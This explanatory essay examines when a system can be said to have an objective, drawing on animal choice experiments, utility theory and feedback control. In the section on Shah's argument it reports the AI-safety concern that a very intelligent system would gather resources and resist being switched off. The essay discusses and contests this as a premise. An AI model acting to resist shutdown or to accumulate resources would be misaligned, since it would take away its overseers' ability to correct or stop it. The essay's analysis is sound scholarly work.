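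The experimental results matched this account. When A was a smell that four neurons detect, the reversals largely disappeared. In mutant worms with two copies of the neuron that detects butanone, they occurred at lower concentrations. The model also predicted a weak effect in a combination that Cohen and colleagues had not yet tried, involving the other AWC neuron. They found this effect, but only at the highest concentration. They suggest that worms may have lost some consistency in gaining the ability to recognise many smells with few neurons.

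As with the dinner guest, redescribing the options might make the worms' choices consistent. Benzaldehyde near butanone might be a different and worse option for a worm than benzaldehyde alone. Cohen and colleagues tested this by putting both smells in the same spot. The mixture attracted more worms than benzaldehyde alone, about as many as expected from adding the two attractions, so the combination does not seem to signal anything bad. Redescription is more plausible for the circle that Iwanir and colleagues found, because worms actively avoided trimethylthiazole when the air around them smelled of diacetyl. Whether worms are inconsistent therefore depends partly on what the experimenter counts as an option.

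### Choice without neurons

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei and no nervous system. It spreads out in search of food, and bright light damages it. Latty and Beekman (2010) used it in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* to ask whether shifting preferences result from the way brains process information. The slime mould's choices were transitive, but they depended on which other options were available.

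According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the slime moulds at first chose a 3 per cent oatmeal mixture in the dark as often as a 5 per cent mixture in bright light. Latty and Beekman then added a 1 per cent mixture in the dark, which was clearly worse than the 3 per cent one. Few slime moulds chose it, but about 80 per cent now chose the 3 per cent mixture and about 20 per cent chose the 5 per cent one.

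The slime mould has no central point where it could compare the options. Each part of the cell contracts rhythmically, faster when it touches food and more slowly in sunlight, and neighbouring parts influence one another. The contractions push fluid around the cell, which flows towards one option or divides itself among several.

Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, note that a poor third option also shifts the preferences of humans, bees, birds and individual ants. They conclude that organisms generally compare the available options rather than giving each a fixed value. The slime mould shows that an organism can have such shifting preferences without neurons. It is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism, because the explanation for the worms' reversals depends on which neurons detect which smells, and slime moulds have no neurons.

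*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that whole colonies of *Temnothorax* ants looking for a new nest are in some situations immune to the effect. A group can therefore choose consistently even if its members, choosing alone, would not. This is another reason not to treat the averages in the worm experiment as evidence about any single worm.

### Consistency and having an objective

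People fail these tests too. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of a lottery experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky had designed to produce circular choices. Many individual participants chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more often than not. Someone whose ranking changed from one trial to the next could produce this pattern, just as a group of worms with different rankings could, so it does not prove that anyone held circular preferences at a single moment. But no fixed ranking describes what these people usually chose, yet nobody would conclude that they had no objectives.

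Inconsistent choices can even serve an objective. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal getting food at the highest possible rate may violate both transitivity and independence. The available options can indicate what food will be available soon, so a third option may matter even if the animal never chooses it. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues argue that intransitive choices can make decisions more accurate when random brain activity disturbs them. In both cases, the animal has a stable objective, longer-run success at getting food or rewards, and its choices look inconsistent only if one ranks the items on offer.

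A worm that ignored its food would therefore pass a consistency test, while a forager that was very good at finding food might fail one. In the least demanding sense of "objective", which requires only a utility function that fits the choices, the worm would have an objective and a forager that failed the test would not, given the experimenter's description of its options. Anyone who thinks the forager is the one with an objective must mean something more by the word.

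## Why any behaviour at all maximises some utility function

The forager failed its consistency test because the experimenter had fixed in advance what counted as an option. If options can be described in unlimited detail, any behaviour passes the test, and a simple recipe gives a utility function that fits it.

Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. At each step, its arm jerks left if a lamp is on and right if the lamp is off. A history is the complete record of the lamp's states and the arm's jerks, such as "on, left, off, right". Suppose we give a history a utility of 1 if every jerk in it is the one the robot's wiring would produce at that point, and 0 otherwise. The history "on, left, off, right" is worth 1, and "on, right, off, right" is worth 0. The robot produces a history worth 1 whatever the lamp does, and no history is worth more, so the robot maximises expected utility.

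The recipe works for any policy, meaning any full rule for responding to sequences of inputs, however the system is wired. A rock is therefore a perfect maximiser too, since its policy is to stay put until something pushes it and then to move according to the push.

The recipe has to score the history as a whole. If it gave one point for each correct action, a robot whose wiring switches it off after three steps would earn only a few points, while one that stayed on and kept twitching could earn many more. If a single wrong action instead reduces the score for the whole history to 0, the robot can't get a higher score by staying on.

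A utility function of this kind satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms because it ranks lotteries by their chance of producing a history worth 1. It can also accommodate circular choices, because complete histories never repeat. The worms' choices among three smells form a circle only if a smell counts as the same option each time. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The airline has taken the traveller's money and left them where they started, but the traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris and then be at home.

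### Shah's argument

This recipe became important in a dispute about artificial intelligence. Economists and philosophers often defend the axioms with what are now called coherence arguments, which show that anyone who violates the axioms can be led into a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny each time to swap what they have for something they prefer. Starting with A, they swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. They have A again but have spent three pennies.

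Some people concerned with AI safety concluded from this that a very intelligent system would satisfy the axioms and maximise expected utility, because it would not let itself be exploited. They thought such a system would gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any aim.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the middle step. Every possible behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, including plenty of behaviour that is not directed at any goal, so showing that a system maximises expected utility does not show that it has a goal. Shah left "goal-directed" as an intuitive notion, but Grace takes him to mean roughly that a system behaves similarly across situations and accumulates resources, rather than flopping about or always taking the option labelled "A".

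The difference matters in practice because a robot that was trying to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply, while the twitching robot on the floor has none. If that robot breaks down, it stops twitching, and the utility function that fits its behaviour is one that assigns 1 to stopping at that moment.

Shah still thought it likely that people would build goal-directed systems, because such systems are useful. But he argued that this is a prediction about what people will build, which no theorem about rational choice can establish. In a comment under Grace's essay, he wrote that he had often heard people argue as if such a theorem could.

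### Attempts to exclude the trivial function

An obvious objection is that the recipe should not count the robot's own actions as part of the outcomes. Suppose utility may depend only on the state of the world at one time, and that for a particular robot only the final state matters. The robot keeps moving between two rooms, although it could stay in either. If each trip uses fuel and more fuel is always better, no utility function fits this behaviour, because after two trips the robot is back in the first room with less fuel than if it had stayed there.

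So the restriction excludes some behaviour, but only when combined with the assumption about fuel. Without that assumption, a function that gives every state the same number would fit, as it did in the fruit example. The restriction also excludes some good objectives. The traveller ends up at home with less money, so a function of the final state would count the trip as a mistake. Counting the traveller's memories of Paris as part of the final state could avoid this, but then the scratches that the twitching robot's arm leaves on the floor count too, and a utility function can give 1 to exactly those scratches and 0 to any others. How much the restriction excludes therefore depends on how much of the past the present state records.

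Even where it works, this reply leaves Shah's main point intact. The axioms constrain how preferences fit together, but not what they are about. Assuming that a system has preferences only about future states therefore adds a premise. That premise may be reasonable for a particular system, such as one that engineers trained by scoring the results of its actions, but the evidence for it comes from the training.

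A second response is to require the utility function to be simple. If the robot's responses to the lamp followed no pattern, the trivial function would have to list them one by one. With two possible lamp readings at each step, the list would need 2,046 entries to cover every sequence of readings up to ten steps long, whereas "keep the room near 20 degrees" fits on one line.

Requiring a simple utility function would exclude the wrong systems, however. If the robot's arm always jerks left, its trivial utility function is very short, and so is the rock's, while a person's objectives might take volumes to write down. A better test is whether mentioning a goal shortens the description of what the system does. For the robot it does not, because "it maximises a function that gives 1 to jerking left" is longer than "it jerks left" and predicts nothing more. Some researchers have developed this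 comparison into measures of how much an interpretation helps with prediction, which belong with the intentional stance.

Shah objects to the demand for simplicity for a different reason. He accepts that the worrying conclusions may well follow if a system cares about something and the things it cares about are probably simple. But anyone who argues this way has already assumed that the system cares about something.

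Anyone can invent a purpose to fit a single sequence of a robot's movements, but that purpose might not fit what the robot would do under other sequences of lamp readings. Knowing these other responses helps us rule out particular purposes. For example, two machines may move across a table in the same way while the lamp stands still, but only one may turn when somebody moves the lamp. That would quickly refute the hypothesis that the other machine is seeking light.

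Yet the recipe already uses the robot's whole policy. It scores every history the robot could take part in, including those that never happen, based on what the robot would have done. Knowing the whole policy therefore lets an observer reject many particular goals, but not the utility function the recipe produces. That function is useless for prediction, because an observer has to know what the robot would do before writing it down.

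### Whether there is pressure towards goals

Grace accepts that every behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that Shah's conclusion matters less than people think. Her first point is that an argument can leave every behaviour possible and still make some much more likely than others.

Her second point is that a creature can look coherent from the outside without being coherent. She calls the twitching creature Alex and supposes that it has actual preferences and beliefs, but no wish to make this exact series of twitches. An observer can invent a utility function that the twitching maximises, but Alex is still failing by its own standards. If it can notice this and change itself, it will do so and then behave differently.

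A more realistic case is a software assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay 5 dollars a week, then upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars for a membership without usable morning classes, a dollar more than the original offer. Someone could say that the assistant wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But suppose it contains a preference for better memberships and a preference for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison. Then it is giving away money it would rather keep, and it has a reason to change.

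Shah could ask what these inner preferences are, if not just tendencies to behave in certain ways. Grace answers with two parked cars. In one, a couple sit happily together. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but a real difference in their parts makes the second more likely to drive off soon, once the couple settle the argument.

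Grace thinks pressure towards coherence can act on a system in several ways. The system may reform itself, its makers may correct it or select a better version, or coherent rivals may outcompete it. She guesses that a creature that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of about twelve than to start wanting the exact series of trades it has been making. Its preferences would stay much the same, but it would waste less and so be more effective at getting what it wants.

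This is plausible for systems that already have something like preferences. Grace herself says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that humans still break the axioms after hundreds of thousands of years. She also says that the coherence arguments may not apply at all to a system that has only behavioural tendencies.

In the discussion under the essay, Grace and Shah largely agreed. Grace proposed distinguishing systems that weakly have goals, meaning that outcomes sometimes affect what they do, from systems that strongly have goals, meaning that they pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence arguments may help explain how a system moves from weakly to strongly having goals. Shah objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all, and Grace agreed that the pressure these arguments describe probably doesn't exist for a system with no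 goals.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made a more basic objection in the same discussion. He thinks that maximising expected utility is well defined in the theorems, but that its relation to real minds is obscure. He compared it to health points in many computer games, where characters die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points within a game, and they have some connection with real health, but nobody knows what it would mean for a person to have forty of them. Ngo also pointed out that when Grace tries to define a preference, she falls back on behaviour, describing it as something that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances.

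Another participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a theory of health points would be a great advance if it helped doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would be a poor guide for designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues. His objection shows that Grace's claim about pressure depends on an account of inner preferences that the utility theorems do not contain, though it does not refute the claim.

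### Attributing beliefs and goals together

To construct the trivial utility function, an interpreter takes the system's situation as given and adjusts the goal until it fits the behaviour. The interpreter can also adjust the beliefs attributed to the system. McGregor and colleagues studied the case where an interpreter knows a system's whole policy but nothing about its surroundings, and may attribute to it any combination of beliefs and goal.

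The framework represents a system's beliefs and its goal with a single imagined environment. The environment responds to the system's actions with sensor readings, and at each step an event called success may occur, which the system need not be able to detect. The system's supposed goal is to make success happen at least once, and its policy is optimal if no other policy is more likely to do so. Whenever the policy is optimal for an imagined environment, the theorist may consistently say that the system believes it is in that environment and is trying to succeed there, whatever environment it is really in.

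Every system can be interpreted as maximising at least one utility function. If success never occurs in an environment, whatever anyone does, every policy has the same chance of success, namely zero, so every policy is optimal. A theorist can therefore describe a rock, a thermostat or a machine that acts at random as doing as well as it can in a hopeless situation.

That interpretation excludes nothing, so the more interesting case is an environment for which one policy is better than all the others. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that such an environment specifies the policy, or that the policy is uniquely optimal. Somebody who knew only the supposed beliefs and goal could then work out exactly what the system would do. The paper proves that the policies an environment can specify are exactly the deterministic ones, which never leave an action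 to chance, so unique optimality doesn't pick out a special class of real agents.

The proof constructs a testing environment for any given deterministic policy. At each step, the environment produces a random sensor reading and has a three-quarters chance of producing success. Once the system departs from the policy, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy forever gets unlimited chances and is certain to succeed eventually, but any departure, however late, leaves some risk of failure. For example, a system that follows the policy for two steps and departs from it at the third gets only three chances, so it fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64.

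Two details keep the optimum unique. The chance of success at each step has to be below 1, because after a guaranteed success the system could do anything and still do just as well. The sensor readings also have to be random, so that every situation has some chance of arising. Otherwise, changing how the system behaves in a situation it would never meet would make no difference to how well it does.

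A policy that sometimes acts at random cannot be uniquely optimal. Suppose going left gives a 60 per cent chance of success and going right a 40 per cent chance. Tossing a coin gives 50 per cent, which is worse than going left. If left and right are equally good, tossing a coin is as good as either, so it isn't the only best policy. In general, a random policy does as well as the average of the policies it mixes, so at least one of them does at least as well.

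This changes if some policies are unavailable. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who must leave a motorway at the second exit. All the exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember having passed any. A driver who always turns off will leave at the first exit, and one who never turns off will stay on the motorway, so both always fail. A driver who continues with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p × (1 − p). This is highest, at one quarter, when p is one half, so tossing a fair coin at each exit is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory.

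The same policy can be optimal in more than one environment, even if it is the only optimal policy in each. For example, changing the chance of success in the testing environment from three-quarters to one half gives a different environment with the same unique optimum. The same behaviour can also fit opposite goals and beliefs. If a thermostat turns the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 22, we could interpret it as wanting the room to be at 20 and believing that the heater warms it. We could equally well interpret it as wanting the room to be as far from 20 as possible and believing that the heater cools it. It would then switch the heater on at 18 to make the room colder still, and off at 22 to let the room get hotter.

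Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in scale and zero point. McGregor and colleagues find no similarly simple relation between interpretations of the same policy, which can be very different in character.

The result means that we cannot recognise agents just by finding that their behaviour is optimal for something. Some interpretations may still be better than others. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would be useful to explain a real system by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does or be doomed. Their framework has no way to rank interpretations, which they consider a crucial gap, and they suspect that limits on memory and computation, like the driver's, may help to fill it. The framework also does not describe how a system holds a belief. For example, a person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits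 without having thought that the square of their number is 49, but the framework treats these as the same belief because they describe the same state of the world.

### When the chooser may be irrational

The interpretations so far have assumed that the system always does the best it can according to its utility function. People often make mistakes, and allowing for them gives us more freedom in how we interpret behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows a person's whole policy and real environment and wants to work out what the person values. The observer has to infer both a reward function and a planner. The reward function here gives each action in each situation a score that represents what the person wants. The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour,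 including any biases the person has.

A person facing two buttons who always presses the left one is enough to show the problem.

| Account of the person | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Choose the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Choose the lower reward |
| Without preferences | 0 | 0 | Press left, whatever the rewards |

All three accounts predict that the person will press the left button every time. On the first, the person wants to press it. On the second, the person wants to avoid it but always chooses wrongly. On the third, the person wants nothing. The third planner would produce the same behaviour with any reward function, so observation alone does not rule out any of them.

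More observation cannot show which account is right, because the observer already knows everything the person would do. The choice of account also makes no difference to predicting the person. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two authors, makes this point about scientific theories that always agree in their predictions. But an assistant who wanted to give the person what they value would hold the left button down on the first account and disconnect it on the second. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy such an assistant follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the greatest shortfall possible.

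When rival theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The first account in the table may seem the simplest, but in such a small example the accounts differ little in complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the case of a real person. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

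Any account that fits the policy also contains it, because applying the account's planner to its reward function produces the policy. The account's shortest program therefore can't be much shorter than the policy's. The three accounts in the table come close to this minimum, because each needs only the policy and a few extra lines. The rational one, for example, gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and adds the instruction to choose the highest reward. This is the same trivial function as the twitching robot's, applied one action at a time.

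The account most people would find sensible has to specify what the person wants, which mistakes they make in pursuing it, and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would separate what people thought the chocolate was worth from the effect of the digits, and do the same for every other bias. The policy already includes what people paid, but not which part of the payment was a mistake. The sensible account has to add that information, so it is probably longer than the three degenerate ones.

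Simplicity is also no help in choosing between the sensible account and its opposite. Reversing all the rewards and making the planner treat every reward as its negative adds little more than two minus signs to the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate accounts are close to the simplest, and that the opposite account is about as simple as the sensible one, provided that the programming language is reasonable. This condition is needed because somebody could invent a language in which a single symbol stood for the sensible account. They only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex, citing the variety of human judgements about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple method for inferring values from behaviour.

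People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. For example, when somebody trips on a staircase, hardly anyone supposes that they wanted to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that they could not have learned these beliefs from observing behaviour alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions.

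### What has to be added

A claim that a system has an objective is substantive only if some behaviour would count against it. The claim that a thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees describes an outcome without mentioning what the thermostat does, so we can test it by opening a window. If the contact has fused shut and the room climbs to 30 degrees, the claim is false. The trivial utility function fits the thermostat whether it works or not, because it gives 1 to whatever the working thermostat does and, after one revision, 1 to whatever the broken one does.

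Anyone who attributes an objective to a system has to define the outcomes before looking at the behaviour that is supposed to confirm it. They also have to limit which beliefs and mistakes they will attribute to the system. Otherwise they could explain a room at 30 degrees by saying that the thermostat still wants 20 but believes its heater is a fan. Its sensor and construction don't support attributing that belief, but the utility function contains no information about the thermostat's internal workings or history.

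There can be a reason to name one outcome as a system's objective even if the system has no mind. A mechanism that corrects disturbances would give such a reason, and a history of selection or a gain in predictive power might too. Shah expected that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, so inner representation is another possible reason.

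## Goal-seeking by feedback, without a plan

A mechanism that corrects disturbances singles out one outcome, because the system keeps returning to it. Such a mechanism usually works by negative feedback, in which a deviation from some value causes a change that reduces the deviation. A room thermostat and a swimming bacterium both work this way, and neither compares possible futures. They differ in what they hold steady and in what determines the value they return to.

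### The thermostat

A digital thermostat repeatedly compares its sensor reading with the stored setting and switches the heater on or off. If it switched at exactly 20 degrees, the heater would turn on and off constantly, so designers leave a gap between the two switching temperatures. For example, the heater might come on at 19.5 degrees and go off at 20.5.

On a cold day, heat loss might cool the room by 1.5 degrees an hour, while the heater alone would warm it by 6. With the heater on, the room gains 4.5 degrees an hour and takes about 13 minutes to climb from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees. It takes 40 minutes to fall back after the heater switches off, so the heater runs for a quarter of the time.

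Now somebody opens a window, and the heat loss doubles to 3 degrees an hour. The room cools from 20.5 to 19.5 degrees in 20 minutes and takes another 20 minutes to warm back up. The heater now runs half the time, but the temperature stays between the same two limits. No part of the thermostat detects the open window. The room gets more heat only because its temperature reaches the switching points at different times.

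Feedback can hold a value only within the limits of the equipment. If the heat loss at 20 degrees exceeds 6 degrees an hour, the room cools even though the heater stays on. The cooling stops when the room is close enough to the outdoor temperature for the heater to match the loss.

Some controllers vary the heater's power instead of switching it on and off. The simplest kind sets the power in proportion to the shortfall, which leaves a permanent error. If each degree of shortfall adds 3 degrees an hour of heating, a room that loses 1.5 degrees an hour settles half a degree below the 20-degree target, because at 20 degrees the heater would get no power. Engineers remove this error with integral feedback, in which the controller adds up the shortfall over time. The power then keeps rising while the room is too cold and stops changing only when the room is at 20 degrees.

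### The bacterium

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, uses a chemical version of integral feedback. The cell is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by using motors to rotate several long filaments. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run, typically lasting about a second. When some motors reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then swims off in a new, largely random direction.

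The cell reaches food even though it can't steer towards it. It tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so runs that happen to lead towards food last longer. Suppose runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds, runs away from it last 1 second, and the cell swims ten body lengths a second. One run of each kind then brings it five body lengths closer.

To do this, the cell has to detect whether conditions are improving. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that a related bacterium, *Salmonella*, does so by comparing concentrations over time. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into liquid with a higher concentration of an attractive chemical, spread evenly throughout. The bacteria swam smoothly for a while, as if heading towards food, even though no direction was better than any other. A sudden drop in concentration made them tumble more. In later experiments, *E. coli*'s tumbling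 depended on how the concentration over roughly the last second compared with that over the three seconds before.

The comparison depends on a fast process and a slow one. In the fast process, receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme that activates a messenger protein, which then makes the motors reverse. More receptor activity therefore means more tumbling. When an attractive chemical binds to the receptors, their activity falls and the cell keeps running. With only this process, a cell in rich surroundings would have permanently low receptor activity and would respond poorly to further improvement.

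The slow process restores the activity. One enzyme attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and another removes them. The tags make a receptor more active. In a standard simplified model, the first enzyme adds tags at a constant rate, while the second removes them only from active receptors. If m is the average number of tags on a receptor and A is the receptors' activity, then

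dm/dt = k_R − k_B × A,

where k_R and k_B are the rates at which the two enzymes work. The number of tags stops changing only when A equals k_R/k_B. The concentration of the chemical does not appear in this equation, so the activity returns to the same value whatever the background level.

For example, if k_R is 1 and k_B is 3 in some units, the resting activity is one third. If a rise in sugar cuts the activity to 0.1, tags accumulate at a rate of 1 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the activity starts to climb. The rate falls to 0.4 when the activity reaches 0.2, and to zero when it reaches one third. The number of tags therefore records the running total of past departures from the resting value. The activity depends on both the binding, which reflects the present concentration, and the tags, which change slowly and so reflect the concentration of a few seconds ago.

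Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed this kind of mechanism in 1997, and Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues identified it as integral feedback in 2000. Between those papers, Uri Alon and colleagues tested it by changing the amounts of the enzymes in living cells. The resting rate of tumbling changed, but the cells still returned to it almost exactly after a change in the attractive chemical. In the equation, too, changing k_R moves the resting value without preventing the return. The return fails at very high concentrations of the chemical because each receptor has only a few places for tags.

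The nearest thing to a set point in the cell is the ratio k_R/k_B, the activity at which two opposing reactions balance. No molecule stores this number, and nothing subtracts the activity from it. The feedback loop holds receptor activity, and so tumbling, steady around this set point, but the cell has no preferred sugar concentration at which it stops swimming towards more. While the bacterium is making good progress towards more sugar, the rising concentration keeps its receptor activity below the set point.

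### Plasticity, persistence and basins

Thermostats and bacteria are good cases for the systems account, the view of Gerd Sommerhoff and Nagel that a system has a goal because of how its parts are organised. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates Sommerhoff's analysis with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the hunter's posture vary from shot to shot. The hunter's brain regulates successfully if, for each of these disturbances, its activity combines with the movement of bird and gun to produce a hit. For a thermostat, the disturbances are open windows and cold weather, and the good outcomes are temperatures near 20°C.

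Both systems show Nagel's two marks of a goal, plasticity and persistence, but to different degrees. The thermostat persists when somebody opens a window, but it has little plasticity. It can bring the room to 20 degrees from many starting temperatures, but only in one way. The bacterium also has one basic method, but its tumbles are random, so it takes a different path each time and recovers from many wrong turns.

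In *Teleology*, the biologist Daniel McShea proposes that goal-directed systems have these two marks because they move inside a larger field that directs them. A homing torpedo moves through the sound spreading from its target ship, and a cell in an embryo moves through chemical gradients. Wherever the torpedo starts or strays, the sound is there to turn it toward the ship. Since this larger field already exists, the torpedo's behavior no longer seems to require a future goal that reaches back in time to guide it. McShea adds that the field's direction must be balanced with freedom to wander, because without that freedom the system would have no errors to recover from.

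The bacterium fits this description well. The sugar gradient is the field, and the tumbles provide the freedom. But the goal depends on the system's internal organisation as well as the field. A mutant that lacks the right receptors can swim in the same gradient without climbing it, and two thermostats on the same wall respond differently to the same air if their settings differ.

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of configurations, its basin of attraction, into a smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The optimizing system is therefore the thermostat, heater and room together, not the thermostat alone. Flint does not divide this system into a part that directs and a part that follows, and he compares asking which part does the optimizing to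 asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly moves the guess a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². A guess of 1 moves to 1.004 and eventually reaches about 1.414. If somebody changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next step moves it to 2.916, and it still ends at about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody changed a variable they were using.

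The definition excludes satellites, billiard balls and bottle caps. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit, and billiard balls come to rest in a different arrangement if somebody moves one while they are rolling. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a molecule outside has no tendency to go back in.

### Marbles and missing streams

The marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push, so it seems to have both of Nagel's marks. To exclude it, he added a condition he called orthogonality, which requires that the variables in the process can vary independently. Any room temperature could in principle occur with the heater on or off, and only the thermostat links the two. In the bowl, the marble's position fixes the force on it by simple physical law. Okasha finds the condition somewhat obscure, and it is hard to apply consistently. Once the thermostat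 is connected, the temperature and the heater's last state fix what the heater does next. In a bowl of another shape, the force on the marble at the same position could be different. The condition excludes the marble only if we treat the thermostat's wiring as variable and the bowl's shape as fixed.

Flint accepts the marble, or in his version a ball in a valley, as a weak case of optimization. The ball recovers from changes in its position and speed, but a barrier will stop it. An added robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint sees a continuous range between the ball alone and the ball with the robot, with no point at which optimization begins. This reply is consistent, but it means a system can have an objective in this sense just by having a stable resting place.

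Robustness does not clearly separate the thermostat from the marble either, because a thermostat cannot compensate for a broken heater. Retargetability, another of Flint's measures, separates them more clearly. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change gives it a different target while leaving it equally robust. Turning the thermostat's dial makes the room settle at another temperature, but no tiny change would make the marble settle halfway up the side. Flint puts a tree between these extremes, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells. A bacterium is easier to retarget than a tree, since it has only one cell and altering a receptor gene can change which chemicals attract it.

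On McShea's account, the marble also seems to be goal-directed, since gravity surrounds it and brings it back from wherever it rolls. McShea does not want to call a helium atom in a balloon goal-directed, even though moving the balloon three centimetres moves the atom three centimetres on average. He could perhaps exclude the marble because it has too little freedom, but shaking the bowl would give it more freedom without obviously giving it a goal.

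The systems account has more trouble when the thing sought does not exist. A salmon returns from the sea to breed in the stream where it hatched. If the stream has dried up, no signal can come from it, yet biologists would still describe the salmon as trying to reach it. Okasha thinks this case undermines any attempt to define goals by feedback alone. The problem does not arise for the thermostat because its goal is a condition of the room, and the room exists even when it is too cold.

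On Flint's definition, the loss of the stream puts the salmon and its surroundings outside the basin of attraction, so the system no longer has that target. This accurately describes where the fish will end up, but it doesn't explain why this salmon heads up one river rather than another. A defender of the definition could say that the salmon's goal is the place it would have reached if the stream had been flowing.

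That helps, but it doesn't explain what makes the claim about the flowing stream true. In the 1970s Arthur Hasler and colleagues exposed young coho salmon to an artificial chemical. When the fish returned as adults to spawn, most of those recovered had entered a stream that the researchers had scented with it. A salmon therefore heads for a particular stream partly because it remembers a smell, and it still has that memory when the stream is dry. Okasha concludes that it is better to appeal directly to such internal factors than to keep defining goals by actual or hypothetical behaviour.

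McShea has a possible reply, because he suggests, while saying that he is speculating, that wants are fields too. He imagines setting off for the post office, stopping to pick up a newspaper and take a phone call, and then detouring around a closed road. The want keeps bringing him back to the errand. It could survive the demolition of the post office, so the missing goal would no longer be a problem. But this field is inside the person, and it explains the behaviour in much the same way as an inner state would.

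### Several end states for one behaviour

A single behaviour can lead to many end states at once. When a thermostat works, the room is near 20 degrees, the sensor is near 20 degrees, and the heater runs for a certain share of the time. Interventions can change some of these without changing the others. Opening the window changes how much the heater runs but not the temperature, and the candle in the earlier example warms the sensor but not the room. The device therefore controls the sensor's temperature, and it controls the room's only as long as the two match.

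In experiments in the 1960s, Julius Adler found that *E. coli* gather around some chemicals they can't use as food, if these resemble chemicals their receptors detect, and ignore some chemicals they can use. The bacteria therefore move toward high concentrations of whatever affects their receptors in the right way, which is usually, but not always, food.

Some candidate goals are much harder to separate. A bacterium that has reached the sugar is surrounded by a high concentration of it, has sugar bound to many of its receptors, and has many tags on those receptors. The systems account gives no clear reason to call one of these the goal and the others steps towards it or side effects of it.

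Flint allows a system to have many targets, such as the countless full-sized shapes a tree may grow into. But the definition does not fix how large the target set should be. The thermostat brings the room to between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, and therefore also to between 15 and 25. Both ranges are smaller than the range of temperatures it can start from. If the square-root program starts at −1, it ends near −1.414, and if it starts at 0, it never moves, so whether it has one target or several depends on which starting points the analyst includes. An observer can use interventions to reject many proposed goals, but has to choose among the rest on other grounds.

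### The steam-engine governor

James Watt's governor controlled the speed of steam engines. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens again. The governor takes no readings and, unlike a thermostat, stores no setting.

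Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give a standard set of equations for the machine. It settles where

cos ψ = G/k and n²ω² = g/(l × cos ψ).

Here ψ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, G is the load on the engine, and k relates the height of the balls to the engine's turning force. ω is the flywheel's speed, n the gear ratio, g the strength of gravity, and l the length of the arms. Combining the two equations gives ω² = gk/(n²lG), so the speed depends on the load. If the load increases by 10 per cent, the engine settles at a speed about 5 per cent lower. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, and the balls hang low enough to provide it only when the engine turns more slowly. The governor therefore has the same kind of permanent error as the proportional heater, which the bacterium's integral feedback avoids.

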